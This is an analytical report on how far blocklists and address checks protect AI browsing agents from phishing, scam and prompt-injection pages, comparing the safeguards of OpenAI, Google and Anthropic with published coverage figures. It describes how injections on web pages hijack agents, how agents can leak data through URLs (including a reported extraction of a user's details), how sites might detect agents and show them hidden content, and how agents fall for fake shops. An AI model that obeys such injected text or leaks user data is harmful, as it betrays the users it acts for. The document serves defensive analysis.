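Many of the pages may not meet a blocklist's definition of a threat, because an instruction to praise a product or return nonsense isn't clearly phishing, malware or fraud. Of the 16 web addresses that Unit 42 published as signs of an attack, one belongs to a site impersonating a betting company, which a blocklist could list as ordinary fraud. Another is an article on a personal blog whose hidden text is meant only to waste an AI system's time. Listing the blog would show a warning to human readers, for whom the page is harmless.

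Openly published text can also influence an agent without being an attack. Chen and colleagues found about 70 sites whose llms.txt files included instructions for AI systems on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. In a test on 59 sites, 56.9% of answers matched the instructions when the models could read them, compared with 50.0% when the researchers had removed them. Warning the models not to trust the text barely changed the difference. Blocklists are poorly suited to this problem because few people would want a browser to block a company for recommending itself.

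A second difficulty is that many injections are on legitimate sites. The blocklist operator would have to find the individual page, such as one job advert with hidden instructions, as with phishing on free website builders. If the injection is in a comment, removing the comment would protect agents without blocking the page for everyone else.

Finding these pages may be the hardest part of blocking them. In *PhishTime*, much of the blocklists' success depended on somebody reporting the page, but people can't report text they never see. If an injection spoils a summary, the user will probably blame the agent. An unauthorised payment is more likely to prompt a complaint, though the user may not know which page caused it.

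Companies that run agents are better placed to find these pages. The agent behind *BrowseSafe++* already had a classifier that flagged about 603,000 pages in just over a year. Such companies could send the pages they had confirmed to a blocklist, much as Chrome reports suspected phishing to Google. The blocklist's operator would still need to check the pages carefully before listing them, because language models often mistake harmless pages for attacks.

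A search found no measurements of how long pages written for AI agents take to reach a blocklist. Khodayari and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did not check any blocklists. Google did not mention Safe Browsing when it described its own scan, and Unit 42 published page addresses but did not report when any were blocklisted. The share of these pages that blocklists ever list is also unknown.

Detection times for phishing are a reasonable guide only for pages that also try to cheat people, such as the fake betting site. For other pages, detection time would have to be measured from when the injected instruction appeared, because an injection can be added to a page that has been online for ten years. An outside researcher could usually date the instruction only by comparing archived copies of the page.

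## Address checks built into agents by OpenAI and Google

Developers can limit the harm a malicious page does even if it isn't on a blocklist. OpenAI has published a check against one kind of harm, the theft of private data through a web address. Google has published safeguards for the agent in Chrome, and some of them work on pages that Google has never seen.

### OpenAI's check on addresses

When a browser requests a page, it sends the site the full address, and many sites keep a log of these requests. If a malicious page gets an agent to request an address that contains, say, the user's phone number, the attacker can read the number in the log. The user may not notice, because the request might only load an image or preview a link.

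A blocklist offers little protection here, since the attacker's site can be new and doesn't have to host anything that looks malicious. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a prior-sighting check, which depends on whether the exact address has already appeared in public:

1. A crawler collects addresses from public web pages, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
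2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it.
4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. In the second case, the page opens only if the user chooses to open it.

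Because the crawler has no access to private conversations, an address it has found is unlikely to contain anything from one. Suppose instructions on a page lead an agent to try to open an address ending in the user's surname and home town. The crawler has almost certainly never found that address, so the agent won't open it automatically. The whole address has to match, so this is true even if the address is on a well-known site.

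OpenAI considered letting agents open any link to a well-known site, but decided this was not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. People also use far more sites than a short list can cover, so a strict list would cause frequent false alarms, which users would learn to click through.

The check is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An agent could still open an address that passes the check, read an injection there, and email the user's data to the attacker.

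#### Remaining leaks

The protection is incomplete even for that purpose. Security researcher Johann Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of public addresses to open, which OpenAI's technical paper on the check also acknowledges. Rehberger suggests making such leaks harder by stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

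Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI products may not use the check. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, months after Rehberger reported the problem, but left it out of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. Developers of new features could make the same mistake. Rehberger still considers the new check a significant improvement.

#### Effect on phishing and injections

The check may also provide some protection against phishing, although OpenAI doesn't present it that way. A phishing page that went up an hour ago is probably missing from the crawler's index, so an agent could not open it automatically. In the sample of phishing pages on free website builders mentioned earlier, Google had indexed only about 4%. If OpenAI's crawler has indexed a similarly small share, the check would stop agents from automatically opening many of the pages that blocklists are most likely to miss.

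However, this protection would have large gaps. Rehberger believes ChatGPT treats an address as safe if the user entered it, so a user who pastes in a phishing link would bypass the check. The warning is about leaked data, so it might not make users suspect fraud. And once the crawler has recorded a page, agents can open it automatically, even if it is malicious.

The check probably helps much less against pages written for AI agents. A public crawler had already visited most of the pages of this kind that Khodayari and colleagues found, so OpenAI's crawler has probably recorded many of them too.

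#### Changes during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that the check, which it calls Safe Url, also applied to page visits in Atlas and to Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that compiles reports from many web pages. It said that most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. It gave no figures for how often the model refuses or how often Safe Url stops an attempt.

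OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same principle more strictly. It turns off the agent and limits browsing to saved copies of pages, so no request reaches the attacker's site and the choice of address can't reveal anything to its owner. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that a saved page can still contain an injection that distorts the answer, and that connected apps may still leak data.

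Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, infers from this that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI recommends the mode only for people with unusual security needs, but it has not claimed that the defaults are completely secure. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

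### The layers around Chrome's agent

Google's design for Chrome covers more kinds of harm. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, assumes that any model reading web pages is vulnerable to injections and describes several safeguards around the model.

One of them limits each task to sites that a separate component judges relevant. The full design has one set of sites that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for a recipe's ingredients might read the recipe site and use the grocer's site, but it could not open the user's webmail. If a page embeds material from an unrelated site, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that material to the model. Google initially released a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

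A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the action but not the page's content, so an injection on the page can't reach it directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

A classifier checks every page the agent reads for prompt injections and can stop the agent from acting on them. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything.

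The agent also needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the stored passwords. The commitment is weaker for purchases, payments and messages, where the agent will "try to pause" and ask first.

Safe Browsing works alongside these measures, checking in real time whether a page is on its list. Chrome also has a rule much like OpenAI's. The agent can open an address that the model wrote itself only if the address is already known and public.

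| Safeguard | What it depends on | Can it help with a page nobody has recorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing | The page being on Google's blocklist | No |
| Confirmation for sensitive sites | The site being on a list of sensitive sites | No |
| Rule for addresses written by the model | The address being public already | Yes, by refusing to open it |
| Limits on sites | Whether the site is relevant to the task | Yes |
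| Review of actions | Whether the action serves the user's goal | Yes |
| Injection classifier | The content of the page | Yes |
| Confirmation before payments and messages | The kind of action | Yes |

Most of the safeguards that work on unrecorded pages are designed to stop injections, so an ordinary scam could get past them. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a watch, and it finds a fake shop that isn't on any blocklist. The shop is relevant to the task, and putting the watch in the basket serves the user's goal. The page contains no injection for the classifier to find. If the main model doesn't recognise the scam, the only safeguard left is the confirmation before payment, and the user may not have looked at the shop by then. In *ScamWorld*, models working without Chrome's safeguards fell for shops like this in 31% of runs.

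A fake bank site could also avoid the confirmation for sensitive sites, because it would not be on a list of real banks. The rule about passwords should help more, since a password manager normally offers a password only on the site it was saved for.

Google runs automated attacks against the agent and measures how often they succeed, but has not published the results. It offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes much the same design, again without attack success rates. By then Chrome's history marked the pages an agent had opened, and companies could apply an employee's access limits to the employee's agent. Berschadski doesn't mention the separate set of read-only sites, so it is unclear whether Google has added it.

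For Gemini more generally, Google describes a rule against displaying images from outside addresses and a link check that uses Safe Browsing. The link check could miss a brand-new attack site, but the image rule applies to every site.

### Anthropic's site restrictions

Anthropic began with a simpler measure for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. In the 2025 pilot, it blocked the agent from whole categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The agent now asks permission before opening a financial site, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which lists only adult and pirated content as examples of sites it can't open at all. (Anthropic's troubleshooting page still lists banks and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked, so it is probably out of date.) The company admits that it has probably missed some sites in each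 category.

These restrictions cover legitimate sites where a mistake could do serious harm, and sites that Anthropic considers generally risky. They can keep a hijacked agent out of the user's real bank account, but they don't detect fake bank sites. The agent relies on Chrome's own warnings for those, and the warnings appeared when Ukani and colleagues tested it.

Companies can add their own lists, and Anthropic advises them to start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it gradually. In organisations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the agent can't open any site until an administrator permits it. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes similar controls, with separate rules for visiting a site, uploading files to it and downloading files from it.

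Users can approve an allowlist for a single task. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, in manual mode the agent proposes a plan naming the sites it will use, and it must ask again before visiting any others. This resembles Chrome's own limits on sites, except that the user makes the decision. In automatic mode, now the default in the main version of the side panel, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead.

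According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can't open an address it has made up. The address must already have appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. Unlike OpenAI's check, Anthropic's doesn't require a crawler to have seen the page, so it would allow a five-minute-old phishing page if the user supplied the link.

The tool originally accepted links from pages that Claude had already fetched, so the owner of a malicious page could influence where Claude went next. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's chat service. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped the tool from following such links.

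#### Published success rates

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published attack success rates for its current browser agent. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports rates for injections written by professional security testers, counting only the attacks that reached the model.

| Model | Safeguards around the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
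| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Current | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

The 2025 safeguards made little difference on this test. Most of the improvement since then came with the newer model. The current safeguards, which screen incoming content and check each action, stopped the attacks that still worked on Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks it tried, which matters because zero successes in 100 attempts would be much weaker evidence than zero in 10,000. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for another model, Opus 4.8, apparently on a different test.

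None of these figures measures the site restrictions or covers ordinary scams. OpenAI and Google have not published figures for their address checks either, so there is no public estimate of how many attacks any of these checks prevents.

### What the different lists cost

A blocklist, an allowlist and a prior-sighting check make different mistakes.

| Method | Malicious pages it lets through | Legitimate pages it stops |
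|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Those that nobody has listed yet | Very few |
| Allowlist | Those on trusted sites | Most of the web |
| Prior-sighting check | Those already in the crawler's index | New pages and pages with private addresses |

The AV-Comparatives test found no false alarms, which suggests that blocklists cause little inconvenience. They could start to block harmless pages if operators tried to list pages containing injections, because Google found that most pages with typical injection phrases were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection.

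An allowlist works well for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that collects invoices from five suppliers needs only five sites, but one that compares prices across the web would be nearly useless with a short list. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. Willison describes a Salesforce list that still included an expired domain, which security researchers were able to register. The list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, included an Anthropic service that an attacker could also use to receive stolen files.

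Checking whether an address has been seen before lets an agent read most of the established web, but it works poorly for addresses meant for one person, such as an order page or a shared document. People often want agents to handle these pages. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its check stops an agent or how many of those stops are unnecessary.

A prior-sighting check can also produce far more warnings than a blocklist. Suppose agents try to open 10,000 addresses, of which 10 are malicious. A blocklist that contains half of the malicious addresses would stop five. If a crawler has never seen eight of the malicious addresses and 3% of the harmless ones, a prior-sighting check would stop those eight and about 300 harmless addresses, so only about one warning in 39 would concern a malicious address.

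Perhaps few users would refuse under those conditions. In August 2026, Willison reported on an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, the testers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. If users refused at the same rate when shown the prior-sighting warnings, they would stop about one of the eight malicious pages, while the blocklist stops five.

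That comparison is rough, because a command in a coding tool differs from a web link and people may be more careful with their own data than in a paid test. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, which it says would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. Still, a safeguard that depends on users reading hundreds of mostly needless warnings is unlikely to work well.

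Companies can reduce this problem by warning users less often or less prominently. *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Chrome's milder warning for suspicious sites is only a small pop-up. OpenAI can send the agent to another site instead of asking the user. This does little harm when the agent is looking for a news article, since another site probably covers the same story, but no other site can replace the user's own order page.

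A developer can also combine a prior-sighting check with a blocklist. The combination works well against phishing, because a page that has been up long enough for a crawler to record it has also had more time to be added to a blocklist. It works less well against injections, because a crawler may record an injected page long before anyone lists it.

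## What the published rates imply for an agent

Published estimates of Google's coverage run from under 20% to over 90%, so a developer has to judge which estimate best matches the pages an agent will encounter. The newest estimate is from *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers ran an AI investigator on websites with new security certificates for four weeks and confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand. They then opened each site repeatedly in Chrome, with Enhanced Protection on, until a warning appeared or a week had passed.

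The table gives Google's results in the main studies.

| Study | Pages | Clock starts when | Coverage | Median time to listing | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhishTime* | Planted plain pages | Researchers report the page | 93% | 57 min | Time before anyone finds the page |
| *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2023 test) | Planted login pages that nobody reported | The page goes live | 54% | 1 h 50 min | Large attacks, which produce many reports |
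| Saha Roy and colleagues | 439 ordinary phishing pages | The page enters the study | 80% | 1 h 24 min | Most pages on free hosting services |
| *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* | 31,405 free-hosted phishing pages | The page enters the study | 18–45% | 6 h 1 min | Links spread only by email or text message |
| Lee and colleagues | 286,237 phishing addresses | The address enters the APWG feed | 18% | 5 h 48 min | Time before the feed, and protection that exists only in the browser |
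| Kaur and colleagues | 4,042 scam sites of 17 types | The investigator flags the site | 16% at first, 33% after a week | Not given overall | Scams that the investigator missed |

Kaur and colleagues tested real scams in a current browser, so their figures are probably the closest to what an agent running in Chrome would get today. They reported every site to Google immediately, which may have raised the one-week figure. But Google explicitly credited the reports for only 83 of the roughly 675 sites it added during the week.

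Even the 16% figure may reflect some delay. At the first check, 17.7% of the sites were already unavailable, although the investigator must have loaded them shortly before. Either the check came some hours later or some sites blocked the second browser.

The paper also gives a median delay for each type of scam, from 30 hours for fake banks to 142 hours for home improvement scams. These medians must exclude the sites that Chrome already blocked at the first check. Chrome blocked 44% of the fake banks at that check and 70% within a week, so more than half of those it blocked had no delay, and a median that included them would be zero.

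### The chance that a page is on the list when the agent opens it

A blocklist protects an agent only if it lists the page before the agent visits. The chance of this is the coverage multiplied by the share of eventual listings made so far, as given in the first section. It is about 9% after 5.8 hours using the figures from Lee and colleagues, and about 40% after 84 minutes using those from Saha Roy and colleagues. The chance never rises above the coverage, however long the agent waits.

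These results are shares of all the pages in a sample, including those that have gone offline, but only a working page can harm an agent. In the APWG data, about half of the pages were offline by 5.8 hours. If every page that Google had listed by then was still up, listed pages would make up about 18% of the working ones. The true share is therefore below 18%. It is probably above 9%, because the pages that Google listed tended to last longer.

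Blocklists are much less likely to protect an agent that visits a malicious page within minutes of the page's launch. In the 2023 Chrome experiment, Google listed none of the planted pages in the first half hour. The 57 minutes in *PhishTime* understates the delay for a real attack because it leaves out the hours that usually pass before anyone reports one.

How early an agent reaches a malicious page depends on where it gets its links. An agent that handles email as it comes in could open a link seconds after delivery, while a person might not read the message until evening. Such an agent would often be among the first to visit a phishing page, when a blocklist is least likely to help. An agent that picks from search results should open older pages on average, because a search engine has to find a page before it can show it. Both points are inferences, since nobody seems to have measured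 how old malicious pages are when agents open them.

Software could also make an agent wait before opening an unfamiliar link. A week after discovery, Chrome warned about 33.0% of the scam sites in *ReDence*, and 41.3% were unavailable. Depending on how much those two groups overlap, between 41% and 74% of the sites were no longer a danger to a Chrome user, compared with 18% to 34% at the first check. Few users would wait a week, but an agent sorting newsletters overnight could hold a link for a few hours. The delay would also make the agent late in opening links that expire, such as login confirmations.

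### Scams that get past both the list and the model

Google's coverage in *ReDence* depended heavily on the type of scam. At the first check, Chrome warned about 44.1% of the sites that tried to steal login details but only 7.9% of the others. Microsoft's SmartScreen had a similar gap (41.6% and 7.3%). *ReDence* also tested browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton, but the gap remained even when the results were combined. At least one of the four tools caught 61.2% of the login-stealing sites, compared with 17.4% of the others.

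This is unfortunate for agents, because current models are already good at spotting credential phishing but much worse with fake shops. The table combines Chrome's first-check coverage with the deception rates from *ScamWorld*, a 2026 test of six models on rebuilt scam sites.

| Type of scam | Chrome gives a warning | Agent is deceived if the page opens | Agent opens the page and is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
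| Credential phishing | 44% | 7% | 4% |
| Fake shops | 12.5% | 31% | 27% |
| Investment fraud | 13% | 34% | 29% |

The last column is a rough estimate. The two studies define the types a little differently, and the multiplication assumes that the scams Chrome misses are no harder for a model to recognise than the ones it catches, though they may well be. Still, the gap between 4% and 27% is too large for these problems to explain. A coverage figure taken from password phishing is far too optimistic for an agent that shops or invests.

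### Repeated encounters

The more malicious pages an agent encounters, the more likely it is that the blocklist will miss at least one. Suppose that the list blocks each malicious page with probability 0.9, which is better than nearly all the measured rates, and that the encounters are independent. The chance that it blocks 20 malicious pages in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 88%.

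| Chance that the list blocks each page | At least one miss in 5 encounters | In 20 encounters | In 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A blocklist would have to block about 99.7% of malicious pages at the time of the visit to keep the risk of at least one miss over 20 encounters below 5%, and no blocklist in these studies came close to that rate.

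*Building Browser Agents*, a 2025 paper on how to design such systems, similarly argues that even a 1% failure rate in defences that rely on a model's own judgement is an unacceptable risk when an agent can reach the user's money or messages. By the arithmetic above, an attack at that rate is more likely than not to succeed within 69 attempts.

Independence between encounters is the weakest assumption here. Many encounters may come from one campaign, and if its pages share a domain that Google has listed, the list will block all of them. In the extreme case, where the list blocks either all 20 pages or none, the chance of at least one miss is 10% instead of 88%. The expected number of misses is two in both cases, but correlation concentrates them among fewer users.

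If one page gets blocked, an attacker can put up another, and the 20th attempt may be better than the first.

An agent also won't fall for every scam page that a blocklist misses. In *ScamWorld*, the models fell for 22% of the scams they met. If a list blocks 90% of scam pages and the agent falls for 22% of the rest, it has a 2.2% chance of being deceived in each encounter, and about a 36% chance of being deceived at least once in 20 encounters. If the list blocks only 16.3%, Chrome's rate in *ReDence*, the chance over 20 encounters rises to 98%.

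How long an agent takes to encounter 20 scams is unknown. About one in 137 of the 552,809 working websites that Kaur and colleagues checked was a confirmed scam, but an agent doing ordinary tasks mostly visits established sites and should encounter scams much less often. A single careful user might take years to encounter 20. A company whose agents open millions of pages a day would reach that number almost immediately, so a rate that seems tolerable to a user may be too high for the company.

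### Refusing young domains

Since blocklists are weakest in a page's first hours, a developer could have the agent refuse any domain registered within the last few days or weeks. The table below tests this rule on data from Mashood and Nabeel. The second column gives the share of attacker-created domains that were younger than the minimum age when VirusTotal first recorded them. The third gives the share when hacked domains are included, nearly all of which were at least three years old and would pass. The last column assumes that people register domains at a steady 85 million a year, Interisle's count for generic endings such as .com in 2025.

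| Minimum age | Attacker-created domains excluded | All malicious domains excluded | Domains too young to open at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.4% | About 6% | 0.2 million |
| 7 days | 29.9% | About 26% | 1.6 million |
| 60 days | 50% | About 44% | 14 million |
| 403 days | 90% | About 79% | 94 million |

A minimum domain age of seven days would have blocked under a third of the attackers' domains when they first appeared on VirusTotal, and a minimum of 60 days would have blocked about half. The rule may do better in practice, because an attack usually starts before anyone submits the domain to VirusTotal, and the table doesn't count visitors protected before then.

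In the registration study by Lim and colleagues, domains registered for phishing had a median age of 16.3 days when they reached the APWG feed. A minimum domain age of seven days would therefore have excluded fewer than half of them, and a minimum of 60 days more than half. Such rules work better against short campaigns. The median age was 1.4 days for domains imitating the US Postal Service and 1.3 days for those imitating Ozon, a Russian online shop, so even a seven-day minimum would have excluded most of these.

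The rule also works well with a blocklist, because it helps most when a domain is new and the list is least likely to include it. By the time a domain is a week old, Google has had several days to find any malicious pages on it.

Attackers could respond by registering domains earlier and waiting, and Interisle reports that some already do. Waiting requires little except planning. It gives blocklist operators more time to connect an idle domain with others from the same purchase, but that helps only if they look for such connections.

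#### What the rule lets through and what it costs

A minimum domain age doesn't block malicious pages on old domains. The free-hosted phishing pages described earlier were on domains with a median age of 13.7 years. Khodayari and colleagues found malicious pages written for AI systems, and a 60-day minimum would have excluded at most about 5% of them. The Internet Archive had copies of 95.4% of those pages from about three months before the crawl, so their domains had been in use for more than 60 days.

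If 10% to 20% of new domains are malicious, as Interisle's figures suggest, the rule would make the agent refuse four to nine harmless domains for every malicious one. Many of the harmless domains are probably empty, so users would lose less than the 14 million in the table suggests, but some will be sites they want, such as the website of a restaurant that opened last month.

Mashood and Nabeel had no usable registration date for about 15% of the attacker-created domains, so the software would also need a policy for domains of unknown age. Refusing them all would be safer but would block legitimate sites whose records are incomplete.

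A milder version of the rule would interfere much less with legitimate browsing. The agent could read a page on a young domain but would need the user's approval before paying or entering a password there. The user could still get the new restaurant's opening hours, and a three-day-old fake shop could not take a payment without the user knowing. The approval step wouldn't stop a prompt injection, which can do its damage as soon as the agent reads the page.

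### Whether the rates carry over to attacks aimed at agents

The coverage figures above all come from pages made to deceive people. An attacker who targets agents might adapt a scam to the way agents behave, or put a prompt injection in the page. Nobody has published what share of these pages blocklists catch, so any estimate has to come from related evidence.

#### Why the real protection may be lower

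Blocklists depend heavily on reports, and people can't report a page that only agents open. The agents' own records could replace those reports, but at present they don't seem to. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, web agents log their browsing for later review, but none of the systems it covers connects those logs to automated detection. Many attacks therefore probably sit in such logs without reaching a blocklist operator.

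A site may also be able to pick out agents that don't identify themselves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. A classifier could tell the agents from people and from one another by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. It detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare detected one. The study did not cover attacks, but its result suggests that a malicious site could show harmful content only to agents. A blocklist's crawler would then see a clean page even if it posed as an ordinary browser. The October 2026 scan of popular sites found almost no text hidden in this way, so this is only a possibility for now.

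A domain with few visitors can still end up on blocklists. Among the attacker-created domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data that had traffic records, the median had only 493 recorded lookups (requests to find the domain's server), and at least five scanners had flagged each domain. But the sample contains only flagged domains, so we can't tell from it how many low-traffic domains the scanners missed.

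The best evidence that blocklists protect less comes from scams that don't look like ordinary phishing. In the test by Saha Roy and colleagues, Google listed only 18.8% of the NFT scams, with a median delay of nearly five hours. About 74% of the NFT scams had no detections from any of 76 security tools after a week, compared with 3.6% of the ordinary phishing pages. None of the four blocklists caught any of the 31 addresses of projects whose owners took buyers' money and disappeared.

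The researchers blamed the low coverage on the lack of login fields and well-known brands, and a page with a prompt injection usually lacks both too. The 7.9% in *ReDence* for scams other than credential phishing points the same way, three years later and with a newer version of Chrome. (The two results are not fully independent, because Sayak Saha Roy worked on both studies and both drew on new certificates.)

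Google therefore probably lists well under 10% of injection pages soon after they appear. This is a guess by analogy, and the true figure could be lower, because many injection pages are not the kinds of fraud that Google's list is meant to cover.

#### Why the real protection may be higher

An agent has defences that a person with a browser lacks. Kong and colleagues divide a visit into two stages. The model first decides whether to accept an address, then fetches the page. A blocklist acts in the first stage, so if it misses a malicious page, other defences can still act after the page has loaded.

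Software can check the page's text before the model acts on it, and the injections found so far are repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 instructions into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the instructions. A filter that matched those 54 would catch nearly everything in the dataset. It would do worse on new instructions, because the researchers' keyword search favoured familiar wording. Even within the dataset, 144 templates appeared only once.

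*Building Browser Agents* adds that an attacker can write an injection that looks safe to a classifier, or one that attacks the classifier. The success of a filter built on today's crude examples is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

Research on NFT scams gives more hope that defenders can catch up quickly. Four existing phishing detectors found between 18% and 41% of the scams in a test set that also included legitimate NFT sites. A classifier that Saha Roy and colleagues trained for NFT scams found 98%. The AI investigator in *ReDence* also found 98% of the scams in its test, including those of five types missing from its training data. It took a median of 44 seconds per site, which is slow for checking every page an agent opens but acceptable before a payment.

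The models themselves resist most of the injections now on the web. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, the commercial models followed 0.6% of the injections and flagged them in 25% of runs, while the small open models followed 4.2%.

Reused infrastructure may also help defenders find unreported pages. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes a rule to find the rest of the campaign. For the typical campaign, the rule matched all the addresses the researchers already knew about. The system also found 77,391 new addresses, an average of 751 per campaign, and at least one of VirusTotal's 90 engines later flagged 80.5% of them. A flag from a single engine is weak evidence, as the malware studies showed, and some of the 15,070 unflagged addresses may have been harmless. But if most of the matches are right, one report can protect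 agents from hundreds of unreported pages.

The same approach would probably work against a criminal group that put one injection on hundreds of its own domains. It would do little against the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary web content. Site operators had added most of those to their own sites, so there is no attacker infrastructure to trace.

#### Limits on what the agent can do

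Restrictions on an agent's actions, like those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have built, work whether or not a page is on a blocklist. Suppose 100 scam pages reach an agent in Chrome. At the coverage reported in *ReDence*, Chrome blocks about 16 of them, and at the average rate in *ScamWorld*, the agent falls for about 18 of the other 84. Doubling Chrome's coverage to 33% would reduce that number from 18 to 15. If an automatic check instead stopped 89% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic reported for dangerous commands in its coding test, the number would fall from 18 to two.

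The 89% is almost certainly too high for scams, because paying a fake shop looks just like the purchase the user asked for, while a command that deletes files looks dangerous. Still, a check that stopped only a quarter of the bad payments would bring the 18 down to about 14, which is slightly better than doubling the list's coverage.

Asking the user is less dependable than an automatic check. *Building Browser Agents* points out that people may not understand what they are allowing when they let an agent act on a complicated page, where hidden elements can trigger actions. If users refused bad payments at the same rate as the developers in Anthropic's test refused the dangerous command (13.6%), asking them would stop two or three of the 18.

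A spending limit caps the loss even if the software, the model and the user all fail to detect the scam. If the agent can pay only with a separate card limited to $50, a fake shop can take at most $50, even if the shop went up a minute earlier and never appears on a blocklist.
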